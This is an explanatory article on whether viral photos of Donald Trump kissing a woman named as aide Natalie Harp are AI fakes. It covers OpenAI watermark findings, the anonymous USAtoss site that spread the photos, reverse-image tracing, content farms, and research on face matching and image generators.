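# The viral photos of Donald Trump kissing a woman: are they AI fakes, and how can anyone tell?

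## What the photos show and what was found

The photos that appear to show President Donald Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course are almost certainly fake. The woman in them does not look like Natalie Harp, the White House aide named in posts sharing them. The pictures spread on Threads, X and Instagram from Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, into the first days of December. Two outlets tested pictures that fit this description, and both found an invisible mark that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, puts into images its tools make or alter.

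The mark alone doesn't prove the images are fake, because it also appears on real photographs retouched with AI. In *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, Novak (2026) calls the images "almost certainly fake" because no reliable source has produced any other evidence of the scene.

### The first ten days

On 26 November a website called USAtoss, which an anonymous owner had registered three weeks earlier, published an article about Trump and Harp with three pictures. According to the headline, Trump, who is 80, was on an "intimate Thanksgiving getaway" with Harp, his 35-year-old aide, at Trump International Golf Club in West Palm Beach, Florida. The text is tamer than the headline. Its unnamed writer described a golf lesson in which Trump stood behind Harp to show her how to swing a club, and emphasized how close together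 they stood. The opening paragraphs don't mention a kiss or name any witness or photographer.

Those paragraphs are still in *AI Watermarks In Pictures Of Trump, Natalie Harp On 'Intimate Thanksgiving Getaway'* (2026), a fact-check that Lead Stories co-founder Maarten Schenk published on the site on 27 November. Schenk uploaded all three pictures to Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI also uses. Each time, the result was that the picture "was made or edited with OpenAI". The archived copies of the results are timestamped between 09:12 and 09:19 UTC that morning.

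By then a version of the golf-course scene had been on X for about twelve hours. Novak linked to a post there whose ID number, which encodes the posting time, corresponds to 21:11 UTC on 26 November (4:11 p.m. in Florida). Lead Stories gave the date of the USAtoss article but not the hour, so it is unclear whether the article or the X post came first.

The pictures kept circulating after the fact-check. A Threads post that Novak also linked dates from 17:10 UTC on 27 November, about eight hours after Schenk's tests, and the images were still on all three platforms when Novak's article appeared on 1 December. Novak also ran them through Google's detector and got the same result about OpenAI. Two popular detection sites he tried rated the images genuine, one of them as "93% real", so people who wanted to believe the pictures had a result to cite.

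As of 5 December, no further fact-check of the November pictures or White House comment on them had come to light. In September, the White House responded to similar images by telling The Washington Post by email that "this is clearly a fake photo" (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026, *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*). That denial concerned other pictures, so quoting it as a reply to the November ones would be a mistake.

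### One set of pictures or two

Schenk wrote that the USAtoss pictures showed Trump and a woman embracing and "seemingly preparing to kiss", while Novak described a kiss. Novak also found several versions in circulation, some pixelated and some sharper, and could not tell which came first.

The two sets plausibly overlap, though it has not been established that Schenk and Novak examined the same files. The setting, the supposed couple and the OpenAI watermark are the same, and the USAtoss article and the X post appeared on the same day. One of them may also have described as a kiss what the other saw as a near-kiss, particularly in a blurry image. But Novak mentions neither USAtoss nor Lead Stories, and Schenk did not trace the pictures on to social media. Fakes of Trump and Harp kissing on a golf course had also already gone viral in September, and anyone could have returned to the theme,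 which weakens the shared subject as evidence of overlap.

The three archived detector results are for the USAtoss pictures. The comparison between the woman's face and Harp's used the pictures that Novak collected from social media, and would have to be repeated for the USAtoss set. The OpenAI watermark appeared in both sets.

### Natalie Harp and the senator's remark

Harp is both special assistant and executive assistant to Trump at the White House. According to Lee (2026), in *What to Know About Trump’s Aide Natalie Harp*, she types and publishes many of the posts that Trump dictates for Truth Social, his social network, and follows him with a portable printer so that he can read things on paper. Colleagues call her the "human printer". She was previously a presenter on One America News Network, a far-right television channel, which she left in 2022 to work for Trump (Irish Examiner,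 *Who is Natalie Harp?*, 2026).

Few people knew her name until the summer of 2026, when it emerged that she was among the handful who had secretly changed planes with Trump in Turkey in July, after a threat to his life. The Standard's *Trumps devoted human printer in media glare* treats that flight as the start of the attention. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia running for re-election, brought her more attention than the flight had when he mentioned her at a rally in Atlanta on Sunday 16 August. NBC Palm Springs' *Who Is Natalie Harp?* (2026) covered his remarks the next day.

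Ossoff's remark was one line in an attack on Trump as an idle president. *Travel with Natalie* (Schaller, 2026) quotes the whole passage. Ossoff contrasted sailors at war with a commander-in-chief who sleeps through meetings, golfs and trades stocks. He said Trump did not want to do the job: "He wants to build his ballroom and travel with ...". Ossoff added that the two would travel on "their apparently defenseless flying palace", meaning the aircraft that Qatar's ruler had given Trump.

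Ossoff did not say that Trump and Harp were having an affair, and he did not mention sex or romance. Conservative commentators nevertheless took him to be alleging an affair. Novak rejects that reading because Ossoff said only that Trump likes to travel with her. Novak is right about the words but perhaps understates what they suggested to listeners. Schaller, a critic of Trump who admired the line, thought Ossoff had used Harp's first name alone, and the word "their", to suggest "a degree of interpersonal intimacy". Ossoff's intent is open to interpretation, but even a deliberate hint in a campaign speech would not be evidence of anything about Trump or Harp.

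The response made Harp far better known than the speech alone could have. Trump compared Ossoff to Pee-wee Herman, the children's television character, and said that he "would much rather do other things". When the CNN reporter Kristen Holmes asked him about the remark, he lashed out at her, and a White House social media account followed with its own attack. In a television interview the next day, Ossoff called Harp the president's "security blanket". Schaller cites a report that searches for "who is Natalie Harp?" rose by 5,000 per cent. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still reporting that the backlash from the White House and conservative media figures had drawn more attention to her.

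Rumours of an affair between Trump and Harp circulated online. The fact-checking site Snopes called them unproven before the November pictures appeared. It said news reports and a book about Harp's devotion to Trump had fed the speculation "without any proof of inappropriate behavior". Anyone who wanted to pass off a fake picture of the president with a blonde woman could therefore name her as Harp, whom millions of people had recently looked up, and rely on a story that many of them had already heard.

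### What the record of the day contains

USAtoss claimed that Trump spent Thanksgiving at his golf club with Harp. Reporters and guests documented a good part of that day, and they place him at Mar-a-Lago, his estate in Palm Beach. A Reuters photograph reproduced in *Melania’s Mar-a-Lago Entrance Sparks Rumors of Marriage Trouble* (Ornedo, 2026) shows him there making holiday calls to service members with the first lady next to him. He was there again in the evening for a large dinner. *Guests Reveal Tacky Details of Trump’s Thanksgiving Bash* (Wheeler, 2026) draws on a report by the AFP journalist covering the president for the White House press pool, and on guests' videos of Trump arriving with several members of his family. Harp was reportedly on the guest list, along with other close aides.

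Trump could still have played golf on 26 November, since the club is in the neighbouring city and the calls and dinner took up only part of the day, but it has not been established whether he did. The record does contradict the headline's claim of a "getaway". Reporters and guests saw a crowded family holiday at his own house, and if Harp attended, she was one of several aides in a full ballroom.

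A stronger reason to doubt the photos is that nothing else supports the scene they show. Aides and security staff accompany a president to a golf course, and other players are often nearby, so a public embrace there would probably leave some trace besides one batch of uncredited photos. Novak found none in any reliable source. He adds that Harp has not been known to golf with the president, which is true but proves less than he suggests. She has often accompanied Trump when he plays, carrying a laptop and her printer. Her presence beside a fairway would therefore be unremarkable, but nobody has corroborated the lesson or the kiss.

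### Three questions that people ran together

Much of the argument online went wrong because people treated three questions as one: who the woman is, whether the scene took place, and whether anyone used AI to create or edit the file. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Novak compared one of the viral images with a photograph of Harp at a bill signing in the Oval Office in February 2026 and concluded that they show different faces. This rules out the name given in the posts, but it doesn't show that the picture is fake, because a genuine photograph of some other woman would fail the same comparison. A perfect likeness wouldn't have shown that the picture was real either, since image generators can produce convincing faces of heavily photographed people.

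Witnesses, other cameras and the president's known movements that day could help establish whether the scene at the golf course took place. So could the picture's provenance, the record of where it came from and which tools processed it. A news agency's photograph normally comes with the photographer's name, the place and the date, as the Reuters picture from Mar-a-Lago does. Nobody has supplied comparable details for the golf-course images. Missing provenance is common on social media and doesn't prove forgery, but it leaves the picture itself as the only evidence for the claim.

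The remaining question is about the file, and answering it requires distinguishing AI-generated images from AI-edited photos. An AI-generated image is a scene produced entirely by an AI model, without a camera, as when someone types "two golfers hugging at sunset" and gets a picture of it. An AI-edited photo is a camera photo that an AI tool has changed, slightly or heavily. For example, a traveller who really was on a beach might have a stranger erased from the background of a holiday photo. The result from Google's detector uses the phrase "made or edited" because it covers both cases. A positive result therefore answers the question about the file but doesn't show how much of the scene a camera recorded.

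Programs that examine the file work in two different ways, which is how the same golf-course images could come out as OpenAI's work on one website and "93% real" on another. Some programs look for a watermark such as SynthID, a pattern that a company deliberately adds to an image's pixels and that people cannot see but a matching program can detect. Schenk found this mark in the three USAtoss pictures. Other programs, called AI-image classifiers, need no watermark and estimate from an image's pixels whether AI made it. ZeroGPT, the site that gave the 93 per cent figure, offers a classifier.

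Both kinds of program can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive reports something that is not there, such as a watermark in a wedding photo that no AI tool has handled. A false negative misses something that is there, as when a classifier labels an AI-generated portrait a photograph. If the golf-course pictures are AI-generated, ZeroGPT's verdict on them was a false negative. If an AI generator adds no watermark, a watermark detector is correct to find none in its pictures, but a user who takes that result to mean a picture is real will be misled.

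## Finding where the photos came from

Nobody has identified the maker of the golf-course pictures. They have been traced back to 26 November 2026, to an anonymous website and a post on X. Tracing is still worth trying because finding a photo's source can settle whether it is real without analysing its pixels.

In October 2026 a TikTok account posted a picture of Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) identified the original, published in June 2025, which shows only Trump. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, describes similar cases from a list kept by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. One is a picture of an Iranian missile with an inscription about Jeffrey Epstein's victims, which is missing from an earlier copy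 of the picture. Another is a photo of Saddam Hussein in 2003 with a bag over his head, captioned as the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro after his capture in January 2026. An AI detector would have been little help with that photo, since only the caption was false.

### The steps in order

1. Save the post: its address, the account name, the time, the caption and the image file at the largest size on offer. A screenshot is a poor substitute, because it creates a new file without the data attached to the old one.
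2. Run the image through several reverse-image engines, which search from a picture instead of words. Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex have each collected different parts of the web.
3. Sort the results by date, and open the oldest pages to check that they really contain the picture.
4. Download the earliest copy and the sharpest copy. They are often different files, and both are worth keeping.
5. Save the pages in a public web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If a page looks likely to disappear, do this first.
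6. Find out who published the earliest copy.

Early copies matter because pictures lose information as people pass them on. In September 2026 at least two images appeared online that seemed to show Trump and Epstein on a yacht in 1985. One of them had an AI label, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Images Marked July 1985 Shows Trump and Epstein On Yacht* (2026). Cropping can remove such a label, so later copies may not show it.

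A sharper copy of a picture isn't necessarily an older one. Upscaling software enlarges or sharpens a picture by adding detail that the original did not contain, so a sharp version may have been made from a blurry one. The earliest copy of the golf-course pictures with a reliable time is the sharper version, posted on X on the afternoon of 26 November. Someone could still have made it from a blurry picture that was already circulating.

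### How an engine matches pictures

A reverse-image engine reduces each picture to a short code and looks for similar codes, instead of comparing the picture with billions of others pixel by pixel. The big engines keep their exact methods private, but one simple published method shows the principle. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine wide and eight high. In each row, it checks whether each square except the last is brighter than the one to its right. This gives eight results per row, or 64 in all, which the program stores as a string of ones and zeros.

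Most of those answers stay the same if someone halves the size of a photo or saves it at lower quality. Two unrelated pictures would agree on about half of the 64 by chance. The program can therefore treat two pictures as copies if only a handful of their answers differ. Mirroring a picture or cropping it heavily changes many answers, so this method can miss copies altered that way.

Newer engines also use neural networks, which convert a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, such as two people, grass and a red cap. They can find pictures of similar scenes as well as copies of the same file. A search for the November pictures may therefore bring up the September fakes of the same couple on a golf course. A real match has the same folds in the clothes and the same shadows. Each of the three USAtoss pictures needs its own search, since one may have been online longer than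 the others.

### What "first seen" means

An engine can only report pictures that its crawler, the program that collects web pages, has found. Crawlers don't reach WhatsApp chats or closed Facebook groups, and they miss posts that people delete quickly. TinEye's "first seen" date is the day its crawler first found the picture. The picture must have existed by then, but it may be a day or ten years older.

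In April 2026, posts presented a picture of Trump with one eye shut as a new White House release. Duke (2026), in *Photo Of President Trump With Droopy Eyes Was NOT 'Just Released'*, traced it to social media posts from November 2020. That was enough to refute the claim, though he did not establish when the photo was taken. The photo appears to be real.

Dates on web pages are less reliable than a crawler's own log, because a publisher can put any date on an article or add a new picture to an old one. Platform timestamps are harder to fake. X gives every post an ID number that the user can't choose, built from the time of posting in milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2 to the power of 22 and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds. For the golf-course post that Novak linked, the result is 506,892,510,984, which puts the time of posting at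 21:11:25 UTC on 26 November.

USAtoss also dated its article 26 November, but the earliest independent record of the page is a Wayback Machine copy from 08:22 UTC on 27 November, about eleven hours after the X post. The X post's early date is therefore better documented.

No published reverse-image search of the November pictures had been found by 5 December. For the September picture, Nover and Waldvogel used Google and TinEye to date its first appearance, but they did not find who made it. A search that found nothing older than 26 November would be weak evidence that a picture was fake, because a genuine photo taken that morning would fit the result equally well.

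### The USAtoss page and its registration

Schenk's fact-check for Lead Stories is a good model of the later steps, partly because other people can repeat them. The addresses of the archived pages he cites show when each page was saved. The copy of the site's registration record, for example, is from 09:21 UTC on 27 November. If USAtoss deletes the article or swaps the pictures, the saved copy will still be evidence of what it published at that time. However, an archived copy is not evidence that the content was true, and it may lack pictures that the page loaded separately.

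The registration record comes from WHOIS, the public lookup system for domain names. Anyone who wants an address such as usatoss.com rents it from a company called a registrar, which files a record of the rental. The record normally includes the registrar's name, the dates the registration began, last changed and will expire, and the servers that direct visitors to the site. It also has fields for the customer's name, address and email, but most registrars have hidden these since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. Many also offer a service that replaces them with a proxy company's details. A court can order the registrar to hand over the name the customer gave, though that name may be false.

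According to its record, the current registration of usatoss.com began on 3 November 2026, was changed on 4 November and expires on 3 November 2027. One year is the shortest term available for a .com address and a very common choice. The change on the second day could simply have been to connect the address to a hosting company. The start date covers only the current registration, so a previous owner could have used the same name and let it lapse.

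The hidden owner is weak evidence because registrars hide customers' names by default, and the record for a village bakery's website would probably look the same. Schenk also found that the site itself listed no publisher or owner, which matters more because whoever ran it chose to leave those names out. Genuine newsrooms usually want readers to know who they are, and they need sources and lawyers to be able to reach them.

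The date also shows that USAtoss was 23 days old when it claimed to have caught the president with his aide. It had no record of accurate stories or corrections for a reader to check. The pictures could be older than the site, so the date doesn't establish their age.

### The business of anonymous news sites

Young, anonymous sites with American-sounding names are common. By 17 March 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues had counted 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages. To be counted, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without disclosing it, have little human oversight, and look to an ordinary reader as if journalists wrote it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

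The true total is probably much higher. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone. The two figures presumably rest on different definitions and methods, so they can't show growth between March and July.

Most of these sites seem to exist to sell advertising. Automated systems place the ads, and brands often don't know where their ads appear. Downes (2026), in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*, quotes an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC into a firm called HTV, which mass-produced material with AI and posted it with links on its Facebook pages. Some of those pages had millions of followers. The links led to HTV's websites, where ads for fungus medication and the Bank of Montreal surrounded the articles.

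AI has made articles so cheap to produce that it hardly matters if each one earns very little. Lead Stories' *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (2025) says that thousands of them can bring in significant money even if none goes viral. A shocking picture helps because people click on it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, described pages that posted a still image as a silent video because Facebook users like video. At least one page put the link to its article in the comments.

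Researchers have traced many of the operators to Southeast Asia. Paquet and Bridgman (2026) followed 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that sent readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe to made-up news. A larger investigation by Dutch and Belgian journalists found more than 750 pages and almost a million posts in two years. Many of the pages appeared to belong to a Vietnamese company, BeeUp, whose chief executive agreed to an on-camera interview. *Good Morning Vietspam* (Lead Stories, 2026) describes that investigation and reports that Lead Stories' own monitoring had found at least 300 pages aimed at Americans. These counts may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

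Not all of the operators are Vietnamese. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes at least 500 Facebook pages, with a combined 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites that posed as small American newsrooms and earned money through Google AdSense, which sells ad space on other people's sites. Money is not always the evident motive, either. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), a security firm had identified 37 sites in that group, and the reporters could not find or reach the people running them.

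### Whether USAtoss belongs to a network

No published evidence ties USAtoss to any of these networks. Its name, age, anonymity and sensational headline resemble those of their sites, but one person could quickly set up a site like that. Nobody has published an analysis of whether AI wrote its articles. Schenk did not report whether it carried advertising, so we can only guess whether it was run for profit.

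Stronger evidence would be something that separate operators are unlikely to share, such as an AdSense code, which tells Google whom to pay. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organization, examined 139 websites behind false stories on Facebook and found that almost half shared 22 codes, each used by two to nine sites. Sites whose ad money goes to the same account probably have the same owner.

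In the Cambodian case, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate had to combine several clues that were each weak on their own but all pointed to Cambodia. WHOIS gave locations for only eight of the 39 sites, all in Siem Reap province. Facebook disclosed administrators' locations for 119 of the 500 pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. The usernames on 29 of the websites were mostly typical of Khmer speakers. Anyone could look for the same kinds of clues on USAtoss, starting with its advertising code, if it has one, and the Facebook pages that link to it.

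Schenk had written *Good Morning Vietspam* only three days before his article on USAtoss, so he was well placed to notice a connection. He didn't suggest that the site belonged to such a network, but that doesn't rule it out, because his fact-check was short and mostly about the pictures.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Composite Image Shows Donald Trump Having 'Diaper-Related Incident'* (2026) found that another site, usatimes360.com, published an article about Trump and Harp on 22 November with an AI-made composite image of an invented embarrassing incident. Lead Stories drew no link between the two sites. They had similar names and the same targets, and their articles appeared four days apart, but Harp was in the news, and "USA" is an obvious start to the name of a fake American news site.

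### How much a bad source proves

Readers have good reason to trust a picture less when it comes from a site like USAtoss. A newspaper's editors know that printing a forged photo of the president can lose them readers and bring a lawsuit. An anonymous site can close and reopen under another name, so its claim that a scene took place is almost no evidence that it did.

That does not settle whether the pictures are fake. Disreputable sites often copy genuine material, and AFP (2026) found Vietnamese-run pages that mixed real news with fabrications. If a news agency released the same three golf-course pictures with a photographer's name and the original camera files, USAtoss's failings would no longer matter. The case against the pictures rests mainly on other evidence, including the watermark and the lack of independent witnesses.

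We also can't conclude that USAtoss made the pictures. The site may have generated them to go with its article, or someone there may have found them on social media and written a story around them. The opening paragraphs dwell on where the two people are standing and how close they are, as they might if the writer had only the pictures to work from. Lead Stories reproduced a copy of the composite on usatimes360.com, and its file name is dated 22 November and has the form that WhatsApp gives to images on Android phones. The composite had probably passed through a chat before it reached the website, and search engines can't search those chats.

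The same caution applies to whoever posted the picture on X, since that person may only have passed it on from someone else. As of 5 December 2026, no reporting had identified who made the November pictures.

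## Examining the face, the hands and the lettering

Novak points out that the woman in the golf-course pictures doesn't look like Natalie Harp, and that the words on Trump's hat are a jumble in the sharper copies. Anyone can check these details without special software, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. People make many mistakes when they compare strangers' faces, and a program can garble the lettering on a hat when it sharpens a real photo as well as when it invents a whole scene.

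### Comparing the woman with Harp

Novak compared the woman's face with Harp's in a Getty Images photograph from 3 February 2026. He thought anyone who saw the two faces together would "quickly realize" that they belong to different women. Schenk did not compare them in his Lead Stories fact-check, and no other published comparison for the November pictures had been found by 5 December.

A single reference photo is limited evidence for identifying someone. According to *Solving the Border Control Problem*, a study of people with exceptional face recognition skills, matching an unfamiliar face is particularly sensitive to changes in camera, viewpoint and lighting, and to the time between the two pictures. Novak compared an indoor photograph with an outdoor scene supposedly from almost ten months later.

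A more careful comparison would use five or six photos of Harp from news agencies, whose captions name the people and give the date. Some should be from the autumn of 2026, and some should show her from the same side and angle as the woman on the golf course, because a portrait from the front is of little use for comparison with a face in profile. Distance from the camera also matters, because a phone held close to someone's face makes the nose look larger and the ears smaller than a long lens does from across a lawn.

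The most useful features are those that hairstyling, make-up or facial expression can't easily change. The folds of the outer ear vary a lot between people and barely move when the face does. The hairline, the shape of the earlobe, and any moles or scars are also useful if they are visible. Hair colour is nearly useless here because the claim depends on the woman being blonde, and many women have blonde hair.

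It also helps to have someone who hasn't heard the claim do the comparing, because someone who has heard that the picture is fake is likely to find differences, and someone who wants it to be real is likely to find similarities. The person comparing can look at the golf-course picture alongside photos of six blonde women of about Harp's age, including Harp, and say which of them, if any, it shows.

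### How often people misjudge strangers' faces

Even passport officers, who compare faces for a living, are not very good at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney passport office who averaged more than eight years of experience. Students came up to thirty officers one at a time. A laptop showed the officer either a photo of that student taken a few days earlier or a photo of a similar-looking student, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether it matched. The officers rejected 6 per cent of the genuine photos and accepted 14 per cent of the false ones. The researchers had chosen each lookalike from only 17 people of the same sex, so a real impostor could probably have found a closer match.

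Two years later the researchers ran a test that was closer to what Novak did. They showed 27 officers and 38 university students pairs of photos side by side, with no time limit. Some pairs showed the same person two years apart, or in a new photo and an official ID. Viewers recognized only 71 per cent of those pairs as one person, but got 89 per cent right when the photos showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were hardly more accurate.

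The most common mistake in that test was to see two people where there was only one, and Novak made the same mistake if he is wrong. Viewers answered "different" for 89 per cent of the pairs that showed different people and for 29 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person. By this rough estimate, a person is about three times as likely to judge that two photos show different women if they really do, so Novak's verdict is useful evidence but far from proof. The ratio is probably higher for his comparison, because the researchers deliberately picked lookalikes and he thought the difference was obvious.

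Poor copies make the task harder. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* reports error rates of up to 20 per cent even with sharp, evenly lit photos taken from the front, and cites other studies in which accuracy fell when the images were degraded or the photos were taken months apart. The pixelated golf-course pictures are therefore a bad basis for any judgement about the face.

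Neither experience nor the office's training course helped the passport officers much. The course had taught them to compare faces part by part, which is also the usual advice to amateurs, so that advice may not help. Individual ability varied widely, with some officers getting everything right and others scoring below 70 per cent on tests where guessing would give 50.

White and colleagues also point out that people are extremely accurate with faces they already know, so reporters who see Harp every week would be much better judges than a reader who looked her up on 27 November.

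### What a mismatch proves

An altered photo from September 2026 shows how easily people can misidentify this face. The photo, which Trump posted on Truth Social, showed him with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) reported that someone seemed to have replaced an official with Harp. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* also identified the woman as Harp. But Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*, identified her as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, whose face the alteration had made younger.

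If Abravanel is right, an editing tool made a real woman at a real event look enough like Harp that two outlets misidentified her. An AI tool that "enhances" a blurry photo of Harp could also give her a stranger's face. The face in the file would then not match news photos of her, which would wrongly suggest that she hadn't been there.

The mismatch still counts heavily against the claim in the posts. The people who named Harp offered only a picture as evidence, so if the woman in it isn't recognizable as Harp, they have no evidence for the name. Whether the scene took place is a separate question.

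### Have generators seen too few pictures of Harp?

Novak suggested that image generators "likely don't have enough data" on Harp to draw her accurately, because she attracted little attention until a few months ago. This is plausible, but he didn't test it.

A generator learns faces from an enormous number of captioned pictures that its developers collect online. The program turns each caption into a list of numbers and is trained to use those numbers as a guide for reconstructing the picture from random noise. If thousands of captions contain "Donald Trump" and the pictures keep showing the same face, the program learns to associate the name with that face. A rare name has little effect, so the other words in the request, such as "blonde" and "woman", largely determine the result, which would be a generic blonde woman.

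In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many photos of a person an image generator must be trained on to reproduce their likeness. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion, a generator whose training pictures are public, and chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some with very few photos in the training data and some with tens of thousands. They generated 1,000 pictures of each person and used face recognition software to compare these with the real photos. They then ordered the people by number of training photos and looked for the point where the likeness suddenly improved. This avoided retraining the model again and again with different numbers of photos of one person, which they estimated could cost $10 million.

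Two of the models reached that point at 234 photos for politicians and 364 for celebrities, and the third at 369 for politicians and 527 for celebrities. Fifteen volunteers rated a sample of the generated celebrity faces, and their ratings agreed with the estimated threshold in 82.5 per cent of cases.

The raw number of photos can mislead, even if a few hundred doesn't sound like many for a woman who presented programmes on One America News before 2022 and then worked next to a president. On average, only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose caption mentioned a person showed that person. It also matters whether someone appears alone. The politicians had about twice as many solo photos as the celebrities, and Verma and colleagues think this is why the politicians needed fewer photos overall. Cacee Cobb, one of the celebrities, had 706 photos in the data but was alone in only six, and the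 model drew her badly.

Harp may well have the same problem. Many pictures of her focus on Trump, with her at the edge of the frame and perhaps missing from the caption. Developers also stop collecting training pictures some time before they release a model, so the coverage she received in the summer of 2026 may have come too late to be included.

This partly supports Novak's explanation. The thresholds are for old models, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can count the photos of Harp in it. It would help to ask ChatGPT for twenty pictures of Harp by name, without giving it a photo, and see whether they look like her or like the woman on the golf course. No published test of this kind had turned up by 5 December.

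Another, more mundane possibility is that the person who made the pictures asked for Trump with "a blonde woman", and somebody else added Harp's name later.

### What a reference photo changes

None of this matters much if the user uploads a photo, because current generators accept pictures as well as text and can copy a face they didn't learn in training. *FAKE Photos Of Barron Trump, Justin Trudeau Present False Comparison* (Thompson, 2026) describes an example from June, in which someone used OpenAI's tools to alter a real photo of the president's son Barron at a UFC event in several ways.

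A user can also train a finished model a little further on photos of one person, which takes only a handful of photos rather than several hundred. Verma and colleagues deliberately left this older method out of their estimates.

Anyone who wanted to make a convincing fake of Harp in November could have used a news photo of her. The poor likeness therefore suggests that the maker didn't bother, or that the tool failed to preserve her likeness. It doesn't show whether a better-equipped forger could have done better, and the next fake of Harp may look exactly like her.

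### Why generators garble small letters and hands

In the sharper copies of the pictures, Novak noticed jumbled words on Trump's hat. Image generators are known to render small lettering badly, and the design of Stable Diffusion shows one reason why.

To save computing power, that model works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate program expands to full size at the end. Each block of 8 by 8 pixels is reduced from 192 numbers (a red, green and blue value for every pixel) to four. Four numbers are plenty for a patch of sky. But if a twelve-letter slogan runs across 60 pixels of a hat, each letter is only five pixels wide, so one block has to hold more than a whole letter. The program that expands the picture then fills in strokes that look like lettering.

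Spelling is also difficult for image generators. Many process a request in chunks of several letters, so a model may have learned what a red campaign hat looks like without learning which letters make up the slogan. Small errors are also easier to notice in lettering than in something like grass, because a missing stroke can turn one letter into another, such as an R into a P.

Hands are difficult for similar reasons. They take up a small part of most photos, and fingers bend, overlap and disappear behind other things, so a training photo may show five fingers, three or only one. The model is trained on many pictures of fingers, but its training includes no explicit rule that a hand should have five. Embraces are difficult because one person's hands are often partly hidden against the other's back.

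OpenAI has published little about how its current generator works, so the explanation about compression may only partly apply to it. Small details are a more general problem for image generators, because a mistake in a few pixels can greatly change a word while barely affecting the picture as a whole.

### What blur hides and sharpening adds

The lettering on the hat would be good evidence that the scene was invented if the sharp version came first. Novak couldn't establish whether it did, and the OpenAI watermark doesn't show which came first either, because both versions contain it.

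If the sharp version is the original, the generator garbled the slogan and someone later shrank or blurred the picture, perhaps to hide the flaws. Reducing a picture to a quarter of its width merges every 16 pixels into one. A letter five pixels wide becomes a smudge little more than one pixel wide, and nobody can tell whether it was ever a proper letter. The same happens to an extra finger. The lack of visible errors in a blurry picture therefore doesn't make it more credible than a sharp picture full of errors.

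If the blurry version came first and someone upscaled it, the gibberish on the hat shows only that they used software to sharpen the picture. Many different words would leave the same smudge, so the software can't recover the right one and draws something that fits. It would do this even to a genuine photo of a genuine hat. Some recent phones also use AI to fill in detail at high zoom, which can garble distant lettering before the owner has edited anything.

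The same argument came up over the September pictures. A man who had posted the clear version told Nover and Waldvogel that he had found a blurry copy on X and used ChatGPT to "brighten and enhance" it. Hany Farid, an expert on AI-generated images, thought the clear version had most likely come first and that someone had blurred it to remove the watermark.

One way to check this for the November pictures is to compare the lettering on the hat. If the smudges in the pixelated copy match the number and spacing of the letters in the real slogan on one of Trump's hats, but the sharp copy has something else in the same place, then the pixelated copy probably didn't come from the sharp one. This comparison needs the largest surviving copies of both, and nobody has published one.

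Larger copies can also contain errors that somebody has cropped out. Lead Stories' *Image Of Trump Holding Up Frightened Little Girl Is Fake* (2026) describes a picture from May with lopsided background faces and hands that looked wrong. An earlier, wider version included more people, one with eyebrows growing out of the frame of their glasses and another with a partly transparent face.

Someone can also deliberately add a visible error to a real photo. In July 2024, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of Trump raising his fist after an assassination attempt in Butler, Pennsylvania. The following month, posts on X called the picture AI-generated. In *No, this isn’t an AI-generated photo of Trump raising his fist*, O'Rourke (2024) found that the original shows a normal hand and that a sixth finger appears only in an altered copy. Anyone who checked only the fingers in that copy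 would have wrongly concluded that the event was fake.

### How well people tell AI images from photos

Estimates of how well people can spot AI-generated images vary, mainly because studies use different pictures. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people took an online test in which they sorted sets of 20 pictures into real and AI-generated. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50, and people who repeated the test hardly improved. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, using hand-picked fakes from the image generator Midjourney. Participants spent only about seven seconds on each picture.

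People did better in a much larger experiment. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that more than 50,000 participants correctly identified 76 per cent of AI-generated images and 74 per cent of real photographs. Nearly everyone spotted the worst fakes, but only 32 per cent of viewers recognized the most convincing one, and 72 per cent mistook one real photograph for a fake. The paper appeared in February 2025, so its image generators were at least 21 months older than the golf-course pictures.

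*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on fake evidence in court, describes the research as mixed. It cites a large international study in which people were often no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at identifying fake images, audio and text.

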